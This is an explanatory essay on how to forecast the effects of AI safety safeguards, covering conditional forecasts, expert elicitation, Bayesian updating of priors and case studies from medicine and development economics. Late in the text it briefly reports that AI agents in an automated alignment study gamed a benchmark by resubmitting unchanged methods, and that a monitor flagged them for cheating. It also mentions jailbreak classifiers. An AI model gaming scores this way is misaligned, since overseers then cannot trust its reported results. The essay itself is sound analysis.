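Developers who test safeguards before adopting them create the same pattern. Suppose a safeguard has a 59% chance of working perfectly and a 41% chance of being useless, and the developer will find out which before deciding whether to adopt it. If the developer adopts it, the probability that it works is close to 100%. A forecaster who looks only at adopted safeguards should ask how many others failed their tests.

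### Why paying for accuracy may not help

Paying experts for accuracy can produce honest forecasts in ordinary cases, because some scoring rules give experts their highest expected payment when they report exactly what they believe. This may not work when a forecast influences a decision, because the experts can then influence which of their predictions anyone will check.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is one-third. The company will pay the expert for improving the forecast of whichever option it chooses.

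If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert is paid nothing because they have not improved the forecast for wind. If the expert falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The expert's forecast for solar is better than the old one, so their expected payment under the example's scoring rule is 2/9. The expert therefore profits by steering the company towards the worse investment. Someone rewarded for accurate forecasts of AI safeguards could likewise profit by giving a falsely low forecast for the safeguard that the developer should choose.

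Dynomight argues that no payment formula can make traders bet their true beliefs about the effect if low prices cancel the market. A trader loses nothing for being wrong about what would have happened in the cancelled cases, so the bet cannot show what the trader believes about those cases.

Chen and colleagues suggest asking a single expert to recommend an action and tying the expert's payment to what the decision-maker wants. This can give the expert a reason to recommend the best option, but a recommendation does not include an estimate of the effect's size.

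### Fixing the background conditions

One remedy is to ask for separate forecasts under each set of circumstances. In the example of the law, experts would estimate the risk at 10% with the law and 20% without it if the warning signs appear, and at 2% and 4% if they do not. The signs have a 50% chance of appearing, so averaging the two cases gives the correct risks of 6% with the law and 12% without it.

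This worked because the example has only one background condition and everyone knows what it is. Anders_H objects that in real life people will disagree about which conditions matter. The number of questions also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 possible combinations, each needing two forecasts.

Fixing too much can also hide the effect, so experts should hold fixed only what the intervention cannot change. Suppose a law works by delaying the release of dangerous models. If the organiser tells experts to assume the same number of releases with and without the law, the comparison will leave out the delay and the law will seem useless.

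### Adopting at random

A lottery removes the problem without anyone having to list the background conditions. If a coin toss decides which countries pass the law, the warning signs are equally common in both groups, and the conditional forecasts are 6% and 12%.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes that governments using decision markets randomly reject about 5% of the changes they would otherwise have accepted. He thinks occasionally skipping a good change does less harm than imposing a bad one. Governments are unlikely to go further and decide laws entirely at random.

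In the example of the 1,000 countries, a 5% lottery would block the law in 25 of the 500 countries that want it, 20 with warning signs and 5 without. Those 25 can expect 4.2 incidents, a risk of 16.8%, compared with 8.4% in the countries that go ahead. This comparison correctly shows that the law halves the risk, although only for the kind of country that wants it. But if traders bet on what happens "without the law", their forecast also covers the 500 countries that voted against it. It then comes to only 7.7%, which is below the 8.4% with the law, so the law would still look harmful. One reader of Hanson's post asked whether the bets would have to depend on the rejection being random, and in this example they would.

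Choosing by lottery also has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues proved that rewarding experts for honest forecasts of every option requires the decision-maker to give each option some chance of being chosen, even those the forecasts show to be worse. For a safeguard, this means sometimes leaving people unprotected to give forecasters a reason to be honest. Less likely options also need larger payments to give the same incentive, so an option chosen 5% of the time needs payments 20 times as large as one that is certain to be chosen. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) seeks a way to avoid random choices, partly because rarely chosen options make payments highly variable and expose the organiser to large losses.

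With few cases, a small lottery may also provide no evidence about an intervention's effect. If 12 developers wanted to adopt a safeguard and each had a 5% chance of rejection, the lottery would have a 54% chance of rejecting none of them. Random adoption is more practical for product changes, or for a regulator that has to inspect companies in some order anyway.

### Writing down a causal model

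Experts can instead agree on a diagram of what influences what. In the law example, arrows would run from the warning signs to both the vote and the risk, and from the law to the risk. The organiser then asks for the probability on each arrow and calculates the effect. A diagram makes it easier to see what to hold fixed and what to let the law change.

But experts can draw the wrong diagram, and their conditional forecasts will not reveal the mistake. Suppose a second group of experts thinks the warning signs have no influence on the vote, and that the law raises the risk by a sixth, from 7.2% to 8.4%, perhaps by driving risky work into secret projects. They would give the same two conditional forecasts as the first group, which believes the law halves the risk. More precise conditional forecasts would not settle the disagreement. The experts would need evidence about why parliaments pass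 such laws, or a case in which a parliament passed one for reasons unrelated to risk.

Dynomight says that statisticians have methods for estimating causes from data, many of which have equivalents in market design, but warns that "none are free". He still recommends creating more conditional markets and treating them as sceptically as any other observational statistic.

### Early attempts and ratings of agreement

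One attempt to forecast what AI policies would achieve was a workshop that Metaculus held in 2023. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about many more measures, 27 in total, but collected ratings rather than forecasts. Three measures attracted more than 60% agreement across all four areas of risk: reporting incidents and sharing security information, independent pre-release audits, and pre-release risk assessments.

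Such ratings help a regulator draw up a shortlist, but agreement that a measure works does not show how large its effect is. Suppose every expert thinks measure A cuts a risk by 1%, while half think measure B cuts it by 80% and the other half think B does nothing. Measure A gets 100% agreement and measure B gets 50%, although the average expected reduction is 1% for A and 40% for B.

Converting ratings into a prior requires asking experts further questions, because ratings have no baseline, time period or range of uncertainty. Ratings also cannot be added up, because two highly rated measures may stop the same incidents, and adopting both would then be little better than adopting one. Later events can show that a forecast of a 30% fall in incidents within a year was wrong, but they cannot do the same for a rating of "agree".

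### Safeguards against AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of a study from July 2025, gives probabilities for a specific harm with and without safeguards. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put this baseline risk at 0.3%.

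The experts then considered 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a given level of ability. The median forecast rose to 1.25% in a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. Next, the researchers added two kinds of safeguard. AI companies would have to protect their most advanced models against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and keep the models' weights private so that nobody could download and alter the models. Major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median fell to 0.4%.

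The implied reduction is 0.85 percentage points:

1.25% − 0.4% = 0.85 points

0.85 / 1.25 = 68%

That is a fall from about 1 in 80 to 1 in 250 per year. It removes 89% of the 0.95-percentage-point rise above the baseline, which is why the Forecasting Research Institute says the safeguards come close to negating the increase.

The 89% depends on using 0.3% as the baseline. That figure is the experts' median overall forecast for 2028, which already includes some chance that AI will have the dangerous ability. Suppose an expert put that chance at 10% and otherwise gave the median figures. Their forecast of the risk without the ability would then have to be about 0.19%. The ability would add 1.06 percentage points to that risk, and the safeguards would remove 80% of the increase, rather than 89%.

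### Why the difference of medians can mislead

The 0.85-point reduction is a difference between two medians, and the expert in the middle of one list need not be in the middle of the other. These three invented experts have the same medians as the panel:

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.50% | 0.40% | 0.10 points |
| Expert B | 1.25% | 1.15% | 0.10 points |
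| Expert C | 4.00% | 0.30% | 3.70 points |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.40% | 0.10 points |

The difference between the medians is 0.85 percentage points, but the median reduction is only 0.10, because two of the three experts think the safeguards achieve little. The median reduction can also be larger than the difference between the medians. If the three answers were 1.25% falling to 0.05%, 1.7% falling to 0.4%, and 0.5% falling to 0.45%, the medians would again be 1.25% and 0.4%, but the median reduction would be 1.2 points.

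Means do not have this problem, because if the same experts answer both questions, the difference between the two means equals the mean of their individual differences. But a single expert can account for most of a mean. In the table, almost all of the mean reduction of 1.3 points comes from expert C. An organiser who wants to know what the typical expert thinks a safeguard would do should calculate each expert's reduction and report the median and spread of those reductions.

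### Whether the biorisk forecasts state effects

In the biorisk study, experts assumed the same AI ability with and without the safeguards, which held one important background condition fixed. Otherwise, they might have assumed that countries would adopt the safeguards mainly when AI was dangerous, which would have made the safeguards look less effective than they are.

Experts could still assume different things about other conditions. If major economies all require screening of synthetic DNA, they probably also take other biosecurity measures, such as monitoring for outbreaks and stockpiling vaccines. An expert who made this inference would lower the forecast by more than screening alone could achieve. Another expert might imagine that governments acted only after an attempted attack, and lower it by less. Probably many experts simply imagined adding the safeguards to an otherwise unchanged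 world, which would make their answers estimates of an effect, but we can't tell from the medians which assumptions they made.

The rise from 0.3% to 1.25% is ambiguous in the same way. If half of non-experts can make influenza by 2028, AI has advanced quickly in general, so some of the extra risk could come from its other abilities. The ambiguity matters more because most participants did not expect AI to give non-experts such abilities until after 2030, although it had already reached one of the study's thresholds.

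The study assumes that the safeguards are in place, which leaves out the chance that companies or governments fail to adopt or enforce them. Suppose a government thinks that passing the rules would give it a 60% chance of the conditions that the experts had in mind, and otherwise no benefit. Using the medians, the expected risk would be

0.6 × 0.4% + 0.4 × 1.25% = 0.74%

The reduction would be 0.51 points instead of 0.85. The 60% is invented, and an organiser would have to elicit it separately.

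### Business as usual and "pragmatic mitigations"

A larger study covers more risks but describes the intervention much less precisely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland organised between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic harm, included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage.

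The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no further measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The mean probabilities of catastrophic harm for four of the risks were:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
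|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception and cyber-offence, that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" refers to developers or states racing to deploy unsafe systems. Even with the mitigations, each of the 24 risks still had at least a 5% probability of catastrophe.

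Saeri and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the probability fell furthest for some of the gravest risks. Experts may have thought those risks easier to reduce, or known of measures already under way, or the probabilities may have started higher, leaving more room for a drop. Higher starting probabilities cannot explain everything in the table, since the probability for competitive dynamics started lower than that for power centralisation and fell further. But different experts rated different risks, with between 34 and 163 for each, so the comparison may partly reflect who answered.

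The experts considered both scenarios for the same risk, so they could keep their other beliefs, such as how fast AI will progress, the same in both. This made the question closer to one about the mitigations' effect than the question in a conditional market would be. Some experts may still have pictured more competent governments in the scenario with mitigations, and credited the mitigations with benefits that came from that competence.

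The larger difficulty is knowing which mitigations the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of the mitigations short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different packages of policies. One expert might have pictured voluntary testing, and another licensing, liability and inspections. If both expected a 40% reduction, they would have been predicting the same effect for different policies.

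The term "cost-effective" also presupposes part of the answer. A measure that reduces no risk cannot be cost-effective, so experts who accept the scenario must assume that at least some of the efforts work. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts which mitigations would work or how feasible they were, and suggest a separate Delphi on those questions.

The vagueness will also make the forecasts hard to check. By 2030, governments and companies will almost certainly have added some measures, so the business-as-usual scenario will not have happened. It will be a matter of opinion whether their efforts were "pragmatic and cost-effective". A funder could use the Delphi as evidence that experts think mitigation is worthwhile in general, but not to choose between an audit requirement and a content filter.

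### Asking for the effect directly

Survey designers can avoid some of this confusion by asking about both the outcome and the effect. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public to forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They asked separately how much each of six policies would change economic growth and the labour force.

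Their employment results illustrate the difference. If AI progress is rapid, experts expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, but they attribute only about half of that 7-point fall to AI. Someone with only the conditional forecast could easily have estimated AI's effect at twice that size.

A forecaster of AI safety interventions could ask experts to imagine that a lottery had imposed the safeguard on a developer on a given date, with everything before that date unchanged, and then to imagine that the lottery had not imposed it. Experts who take the instruction seriously cannot treat adoption as a sign of anything else. However, nobody can score the difference they forecast between the two cases, because only one of them will ever happen. A conditional forecast can at least be scored if someone adopts the safeguard, so it makes sense to ask for both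 kinds of forecast.

The same care applies to the running example, in which the panel expects 60% of adoptions to succeed and the prior is Beta(6,4). The experts imagined developers who had chosen to adopt the safeguard. Suppose careful developers succeed 70% of the time and careless ones 30%, and three-quarters of those who choose to adopt are careful. Their overall success rate is 60%. If only half of all developers are careful, only 50% of adoptions would succeed under a law that required every developer to adopt the safeguard.

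Neither number is the safeguard's effect. If 20% of the volunteers would have seen harm fall by half anyway, the safeguard raises their success rate by 40 points, from 20% to 60%. The prior therefore describes how often volunteers who adopt the safeguard will succeed, for whatever reason. The first real cases will probably come from volunteers too, so forecasters can check the 60% against them directly. A regulator would need further evidence to apply it to the rest of the industry.

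## Updating the prior on a handful of cases

Suppose three developers adopt the safeguard in the running example, and each time the harmful outcome falls by at least half within six months. The panel's prior for the long-run share of successes was Beta(6,4), with a mean of 60%. Bayes' rule multiplies the height of this curve at each share *p* by the probability of the observed results if *p* were the true share. For *s* successes and *f* failures, the product is proportional to

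p^5 × (1 − p)^3 × p^s × (1 − p)^f = p^(5 + s) × (1 − p)^(3 + f)

Updating a Beta(6,4) prior on s successes and f failures gives another Beta distribution, Beta(6 + s, 4 + f). Statisticians call a prior conjugate if updating it gives a distribution from the same family. Here, conjugacy reduces Bayes' rule to adding the counts of successes and failures to the prior's parameters. The prior has a mean of 60%. Three successes turn it into Beta(9,4), which has a mean of 9/13, or 69%. Three failures instead give Beta(6,7), with a mean of 46%. Two successes and a failure raise the mean only slightly, to 62%.

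Three successes in three cases still leave the forecaster very uncertain. The 90% interval was 35% to 83% before the results and 47% to 88% after them.

### How many cases the prior is worth

The new mean is an average of the panel's 60% and the observed success rate, weighted by the number of cases behind each:

(10 × 60% + 3 × 100%) / 13 = 69%

The 10 is the prior weight, the number of imagined cases that the panel's opinion is worth. With so few real cases, this weight largely determines how far the forecast moves. The table shows the mean for three priors that all start at 60%:

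| Prior weight | After three failures | After three successes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cases | 30% | 80% |
| 10 cases | 46% | 69% |
| 30 cases | 55% | 64% |

For the earlier optimist and pessimist, averaging their distributions gives the prior a weight of about three, and averaging their parameters gives it a weight of ten. Three failures would then take the forecast to 30% under the first method or 46% under the second, so the organiser's choice of method is more than a technical detail.

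Real cases can also be worth less than one each. If all three developers bought the same filter from one supplier, a flaw in the filter would affect all of them. A common approximation for *n* results with an average correlation of *r* is that they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, three successes count as 1.5, and the forecast rises to 65% instead of 69%.

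### Borrowing results from other fields

A forecaster with three cases will want to use evidence from elsewhere. Suppose 20 banks have installed a similar filter against fraud, and losses fell by at least half within six months at five of them. Adding these results to Beta(6,4) at full weight would give Beta(11,19), with a mean of 37%.

This would be right only if the banks and the AI developers were exchangeable, meaning that the forecaster would give any pattern of results the same probability if the labels were shuffled. A forecaster can test this by imagining that one bank and one developer tried the filter and only one of them succeeded. If she thinks either was more likely to be the one that succeeded, she does not regard them as exchangeable. Most forecasters would have a guess, because fraudsters and chatbot users behave differently.

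A hierarchical model makes the weaker assumption that each field has its own long-run success rate, drawn from a common distribution. The model estimates from the data how much the fields differ. If they differ little, it pulls the estimate for each field strongly towards the overall average, especially where a field has few cases. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, a 2014 paper on trials in very rare diseases, describes an earlier model of this kind that combined studies of adults and children.

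A forecaster can learn more about a new field from earlier ones when results in the earlier fields are similar. Suppose similar filters have long-run success shares of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in four fields, each known from thousands of cases. The average is 60%, but the shares vary so much that all this evidence counts as fewer than three imagined cases in a fifth field. If the shares were 55%, 58%, 62% and 65%, it would count as more than 120. Both figures are calculated as if the average and the spread were known, although four fields are too few to estimate either well.

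With only one outside field, the forecaster cannot measure the spread and has to choose how much to discount the evidence. The power prior applies the discount by raising the likelihood of the outside data to a power between 0 and 1. The banks have no effect at a power of 0, count in full at a power of 1, and count as one case for every five banks at a power of one-fifth. At one-fifth, the 20 banks add one success and three failures, which turns Beta(6,4) into Beta(7,7).

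| Power | Prior including the banks | Mean | Mean after three successes with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(6,4) | 60% | 69% |
| 1/5 | Beta(7,7) | 50% | 59% |
| 1/2 | Beta(8.5,11.5) | 43% | 50% |
| 1 | Beta(11,19) | 37% | 42% |

The choice of power can change the forecast by 23 percentage points, more than three real cases could. Some methods estimate the power from the data, lowering it when the new cases disagree with the outside ones, but a handful of cases is a poor basis for the estimate. Three successes are 4.4 times as probable under Beta(6,4) as under Beta(11,19), which is a reason not to count the banks in full. Two successes and a failure are only 1.5 times as probable under Beta(6,4), which helps little in choosing the power.

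The discount is mostly a judgement about how similar the two fields are. It depends on whether the filter works by the same mechanism in both, whether people try as hard to get round it, and whether success is measured in the same way. A forecaster who chooses the power after seeing the banks' results can produce any forecast between 37% and 60%, so it is better to choose the power before seeing them.

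### A trial with 11 children

Doctors who study rare diseases have faced the same problem. Polyarteritis nodosa, an inflammation of the blood vessels, affects about one child in a million and is nearly always fatal without treatment. The standard drug, cyclophosphamide, can cause infertility and cancer. Paediatricians wanted to know whether a less toxic drug, mycophenolate mofetil, worked nearly as well. They would prefer it unless its remission rate was more than 10 percentage points below cyclophosphamide's.

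The organisers of the MYPAN trial planned for 40 children and asked 15 specialists for a prior. A conventional trial would have needed 513 children on each drug and well over 30 years. *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* (Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues, 2015) describes the two-day meeting at which the specialists set the prior. They practised by guessing the proportion of pink blocks in a jar and watching their guesses change as volunteers drew samples. They then answered questions about the drugs individually, discussed their answers and agreed on a single prior.

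The specialists thought the most likely remission rate for cyclophosphamide was 70%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 91%. This opinion was equivalent to data from only five patients. They were much surer about how the two drugs compared, and that opinion was equivalent to data from 39 patients on each drug. They had been even surer before the facilitators expressed their answers in terms of imagined patients.

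The facilitators next described an unpublished trial of the same two drugs in 140 patients with a related disease, nearly all of them adults. The specialists judged the trial's relevance before seeing its results and could revise that judgement afterwards. Remission rates in the trial were 74% on cyclophosphamide and 73% on mycophenolate. The trial had 70 patients on each drug, but it added only 12 imagined patients to the estimate for cyclophosphamide and nine per drug to the comparison, about a sixth and an eighth of the real number. In the final prior, the most likely remission rates were 74% on cyclophosphamide and 71% on mycophenolate.

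MYPAN recruited 11 children instead of 40. The EU Clinical Trials Register's *An Open Label Randomised Controlled Trial of Mycophenolate Mofetil Versus Cyclophosphamide* (2021) records that eight participating sites recruited nobody. In *Mycophenolate mofetil versus cyclophosphamide for remission induction in childhood polyarteritis nodosa*, Brogan, Arch and colleagues report that four of the six children on mycophenolate and four of the five on cyclophosphamide went into remission.

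| | Prior: most likely rate (90% interval) | Posterior: most likely rate (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclophosphamide | 74% (51–86%) | 75% (57–86%) |
| Mycophenolate | 71% (45–85%) | 71% (51–83%) |

Brogan and colleagues conclude that the two drugs have similar remission rates. That is a fair reading of the posterior, but about nine-tenths of the evidence comes from the prior, which was given the weight of 48 patients per drug, while the trial had only five or six. In the register, the 95% interval for the odds ratio (the odds of remission on mycophenolate divided by the odds on cyclophosphamide) is 0.34 to 1.88. If cyclophosphamide brings remission in 75% of children, mycophenolate could do so in between about 50% and 85%.

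Hampson and colleagues argued that the prior was too weak to outweigh contradictory evidence, but their illustrations assumed 20 children on each drug. Forecasters should therefore check the prior's weight against the number of cases they are likely to get, which may be far fewer than they plan for.

### Leaving room for the experts to be wrong

A forecaster who uses Beta(6,4) alone assumes that the panel is roughly right about the safeguard. A robust mixture prior allows for the possibility that the panel is wrong. For example, the forecaster could give 80% of the weight to Beta(6,4) and 20% to a flat prior, Beta(1,1), which treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The mixture's mean is 58%.

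Now suppose all three adoptions fail. Three failures have a probability of 9% under Beta(6,4) and 25% under the flat prior, so the results shift weight towards the flat prior:

0.2 × 0.25 / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.09) = 41%

After the three failures, the flat prior on its own would become Beta(1,4), with a mean of 20%, and the mean of the panel's prior would fall to 46%. Weighting these means by 41% and 59% respectively gives a forecast of 35.5%. The three failures reduce the combined forecast by 22 percentage points, compared with 14 under the panel's prior alone.

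When the results agree with the panel, the mixture makes little difference. Three successes are about equally probable under both priors, so the weights hardly change and the mean is 71% instead of 69%. The mixture limits the error a mistaken panel can cause, but detecting a conflict between the prior and the data requires a separate predictive check.

The 20% weight on the flat prior is also a judgement. After three failures, the forecast is 43% with a weight of 5% and 27% with a weight of 50%. A sensible weight would reflect how often similar panels have been badly wrong, but few panels on AI safeguards have a track record.

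### When no harm has happened

For severe harms, developers may have no incidents to count either before or after they add a safeguard. Suppose five AI systems have each run for a year with a safeguard and none has caused a serious incident. If *q* is the probability of at least one incident per system-year and the years are independent, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *q*)^5. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this probability is 5%:

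(1 − q)^5 = 0.05, so q ≈ 45%

A system with a 45% annual chance of a serious incident would still have a 5% chance of a clean record over five years. Updating a flat prior gives a similar bound of 39%. The developer would need 299 clean system-years to bring the conventional bound below 1%.

The bound is higher still if monitoring misses some incidents. If it catches only half of all harmful years, the same clean record is compatible with a *q* of up to 90%. Five copies of one model run in the same year may also share faults, and would then provide less evidence than five independent system-years.

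A clean record is even weaker evidence that the safeguard helped, because the record might have been clean without it. Suppose the safeguards either reduce the annual risk of a major epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, the median forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk study, or do nothing. Five years without an epidemic would have a probability of 98% if the safeguards worked and 94% if they did not. Someone who was 60% confident that they worked should be 61% confident after those five years. For harms this rare, a forecaster learns more from near misses and intermediate steps than from waiting for a disaster that is unlikely with or without the safeguards.

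### How long a sceptic and an enthusiast disagree

People who follow the same rule can disagree for a long time. A sceptic might start with a Beta(1,9) prior, which has a mean of 10%, and an enthusiast with a Beta(9,1) prior, which has a mean of 90%. Each prior carries as much weight as ten cases. If three adoptions succeed, the sceptic's mean rises to 31% and the enthusiast's to 92%. If all three fail, the means fall to 8% and 69%. Either way, they still differ by 62 percentage points.

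After *n* shared cases, the difference between their means is

8 / (10 + n)

whatever the results. It takes 70 cases to bring them within 10 points of each other. If all 12 companies with published frameworks for severe risks adopted the safeguard, the sceptic and the enthusiast would still differ by 36 points.

Such priors show who the results should persuade. The 2014 paper on trials in very rare diseases points out that researchers who have recorded individual clinicians' beliefs can judge whether interim results would convince the wider profession to change its practice. A regulator could do the same with AI companies and their critics. The sceptic, who starts from Beta(1,9), would need nine successes in a row before thinking the safeguard succeeds more often than it fails. If the regulator expects only four cases, the results cannot settle the argument, and it may be better to look for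 evidence about why the two sides started so far apart.

### Forecasts of a Colombian export programme

Iacovone, McKenzie and Meager (2023), in *Bayesian Impact Evaluation with Informative Priors*, tested several groups' expectations on a larger number of cases. They studied a Colombian government programme that offered management consulting to 100 companies, chosen at random from 200, in the hope that they would export more. Before any results were in, the researchers asked seven policymakers, 11 academics and the managers of ten participating companies to forecast the average effect. Respondents placed stones on a grid of possible effects, each worth a fixed amount of probability. The researchers then pooled each group's stones and fitted a curve to them.

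The programme did not increase exports in 2019, and it appears to have reduced them in 2020, when the pandemic also disrupted trade. How far the groups should have changed their minds depended on the outcome:

- **Whether a company exported at all.** The median policymaker, manager and academic forecasts were for an increase of between 6 and 13 percentage points. The estimated effect in 2019 was −0.5 points, with a 95% interval of −9 to +8. After updating, all three groups' intervals almost coincided with the interval from the data alone.
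- **The number of product and country combinations exported.** The data alone gave an interval of −1.9 to +1.9 in 2019, and the policymakers had expected an increase of between 0.5 and 5. Combining the two gave −0.03 to +2.1, little more than half as wide as the interval from the data.
- **The value of exports.** Nearly half of the companies exported nothing and a few exported millions of dollars' worth, so the average was very noisy. The groups' forecasts barely moved.

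Data from the same 200 companies overturned one set of forecasts, narrowed another and left a third almost unchanged. The yes-or-no outcome was the most informative. This somewhat supports counting successes and failures in the running example instead of totalling the damage, since a few large incidents could dominate the total.

A prior that agrees with the first results makes the forecast more precise whether or not the prior is right, so the narrower interval for product and country combinations is not strong evidence of a better forecast. The extra precision came from the priors of policymakers who had been too optimistic about the programme in general, and the estimated effect on the same outcome in 2020 was significantly negative.

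Iacovone and colleagues also calculated the probability that the effect was large enough to justify expanding the programme, using a threshold policymakers had set in advance. For most outcomes, this probability was well under 10%. It was sometimes much higher for the value of exports, but only because the data had done little to change the original optimism. A reader who saw only the final probability could mistake that optimism for a finding, so a forecaster should publish the prior next to the posterior.

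In the version published in 2025, Iacovone and colleagues suggest that future experiments could use their posteriors as priors. Anyone who does this will have to decide how much to discount those posteriors, because the next programme may offer different advice to different companies. In Colombia, the consulting improved general management but not export-specific practices, and some consultants advised companies to focus on the domestic market.

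### Which AI results could be pooled

Most published results on AI safeguards come from tests, whereas a case in the running example is a fall in incidents during use. To update Beta(6,4) with test results, a forecaster therefore has to discount them and decide how many cases they represent.

One candidate is Anthropic's classifiers, separate models that screen conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for dangerous content such as help making chemical weapons. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifiers had reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% on 10,000 synthetic prompts. A 2026 successor screened each reply together with its prompt and needed far less computing power.

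The first version was a clear success by the standard of halving harmful replies in a test. Counting every later version as another success would exaggerate the evidence, because the same company refined the same idea after learning where the earlier version was weak. The whole series counts as little more than one case when estimating whether other developers can make such classifiers work. It is even weaker evidence about incidents in use, because the test prompts were fixed and real attackers can change theirs when a developer adds a classifier.

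In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment of that severity. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, but says that the most worrying behaviours remain difficult to find before release.

A second candidate provides ten results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). The agents worked on one failure at a time, trying methods on small open models and comparing the results. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, the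 best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

At most nine of the ten results would count as successes in the running example. Success there requires closing half of the gap, which is roughly the same as halving the failure rate, and the 26% result does not meet that threshold.

The scores also come from the best of roughly 150 methods per failure, which Chen and colleagues say biases them upwards. If 150 useless methods differed only by random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would appear to gain about 8 points. Some agents exploited this noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly through such resubmissions, and the researchers excluded them. The unseen benchmark is the better evidence because the agents could not select methods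 by their scores on it.

Selection matters even more if the forecaster wants to know whether a newly proposed safeguard will work, because the best of 150 attempts shows what a long search can find. The study's human baseline is closer to an ordinary proposal, since 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas and could not revise them after seeing results. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and for three of those no idea both improved safety and passed the check on general ability. On deception, the human methods closed an average of 20% of the gap, while the agents' best methods closed 85%. The study therefore gives very different success rates depending on whether the forecaster counts proposals or the winners of a search.

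For each failure, Chen and colleagues also picked the usable model with the most room to improve, and they left out benchmarks on which it already scored above 90%. Because the models and benchmarks differ, a larger gain on deception than on sycophancy does not show that deception is easier to reduce. For the same reason, the ten results are not obviously exchangeable with one another, let alone with the effect of a safeguard on a commercial chatbot.

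A developer might also reject some of the winning methods. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. These methods passed the check because it could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The ten results share other possible sources of error. The same kind of agent designed all the methods, and another Claude model was both auditor and judge in a further test that used simulated conversations. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research may contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues consider their own task safer because fixed benchmarks decide whether a method works, but a flaw in how the benchmarks measure a failure could still mislead both humans and agents. Chen and colleagues dropped "reliably" from the title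 of their first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

An earlier study, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), does not add much independent evidence. It used a different automated agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. Both studies came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and both covered two of these three failures.

One experiment in the August study is closer to commercial use. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to address all ten failures together in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is a single result in simulated conversations, and the researchers did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

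To see how much these doubts matter, suppose nine of the ten mitigations count as successes. Adding all ten to Beta(6,4) at full weight gives Beta(15,5) and raises the forecast from 60% to 75%. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, the ten carry only as much information as 1.8 independent results. Weighting those by one-fifth, because they come from tests rather than actual use, leaves about 0.36 of a case, which raises the forecast from 60% to only 61%.

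The correlation and the one-fifth are invented, and another forecaster could defend higher or lower values. A developer could replace the one-fifth with a value based on evidence by deploying one of these methods and publishing the rate of harmful incidents before and after. That one deployment would add more to the forecast than all ten test results do at this discount.

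## Predictive checks: comparing the forecast with what happened

Bayes' rule will combine a prior with any results, including results that should make the forecaster doubt the prior. To look for such problems, the forecaster can run a predictive check, which means working out which results the forecast makes likely and comparing them with plausible or actual results.

### What the prior implies before any results

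A prior predictive check uses the prior alone. The panel's prior for the safeguard, Beta(6,4), behaves like six successes and four failures, so the first adoption has a 4/10 chance of failing. If it fails, the second has a 5/11 chance of failing, and after two failures the third has a 6/12 chance. The probability of no successes in three cases is therefore

4/10 × 5/11 × 6/12 = 9%

For exactly one success, the forecaster multiplies the chances in the same way and then triples the product, because the success could come first, second or third:

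3 × (6 × 4 × 5) / (10 × 11 × 12) = 27%

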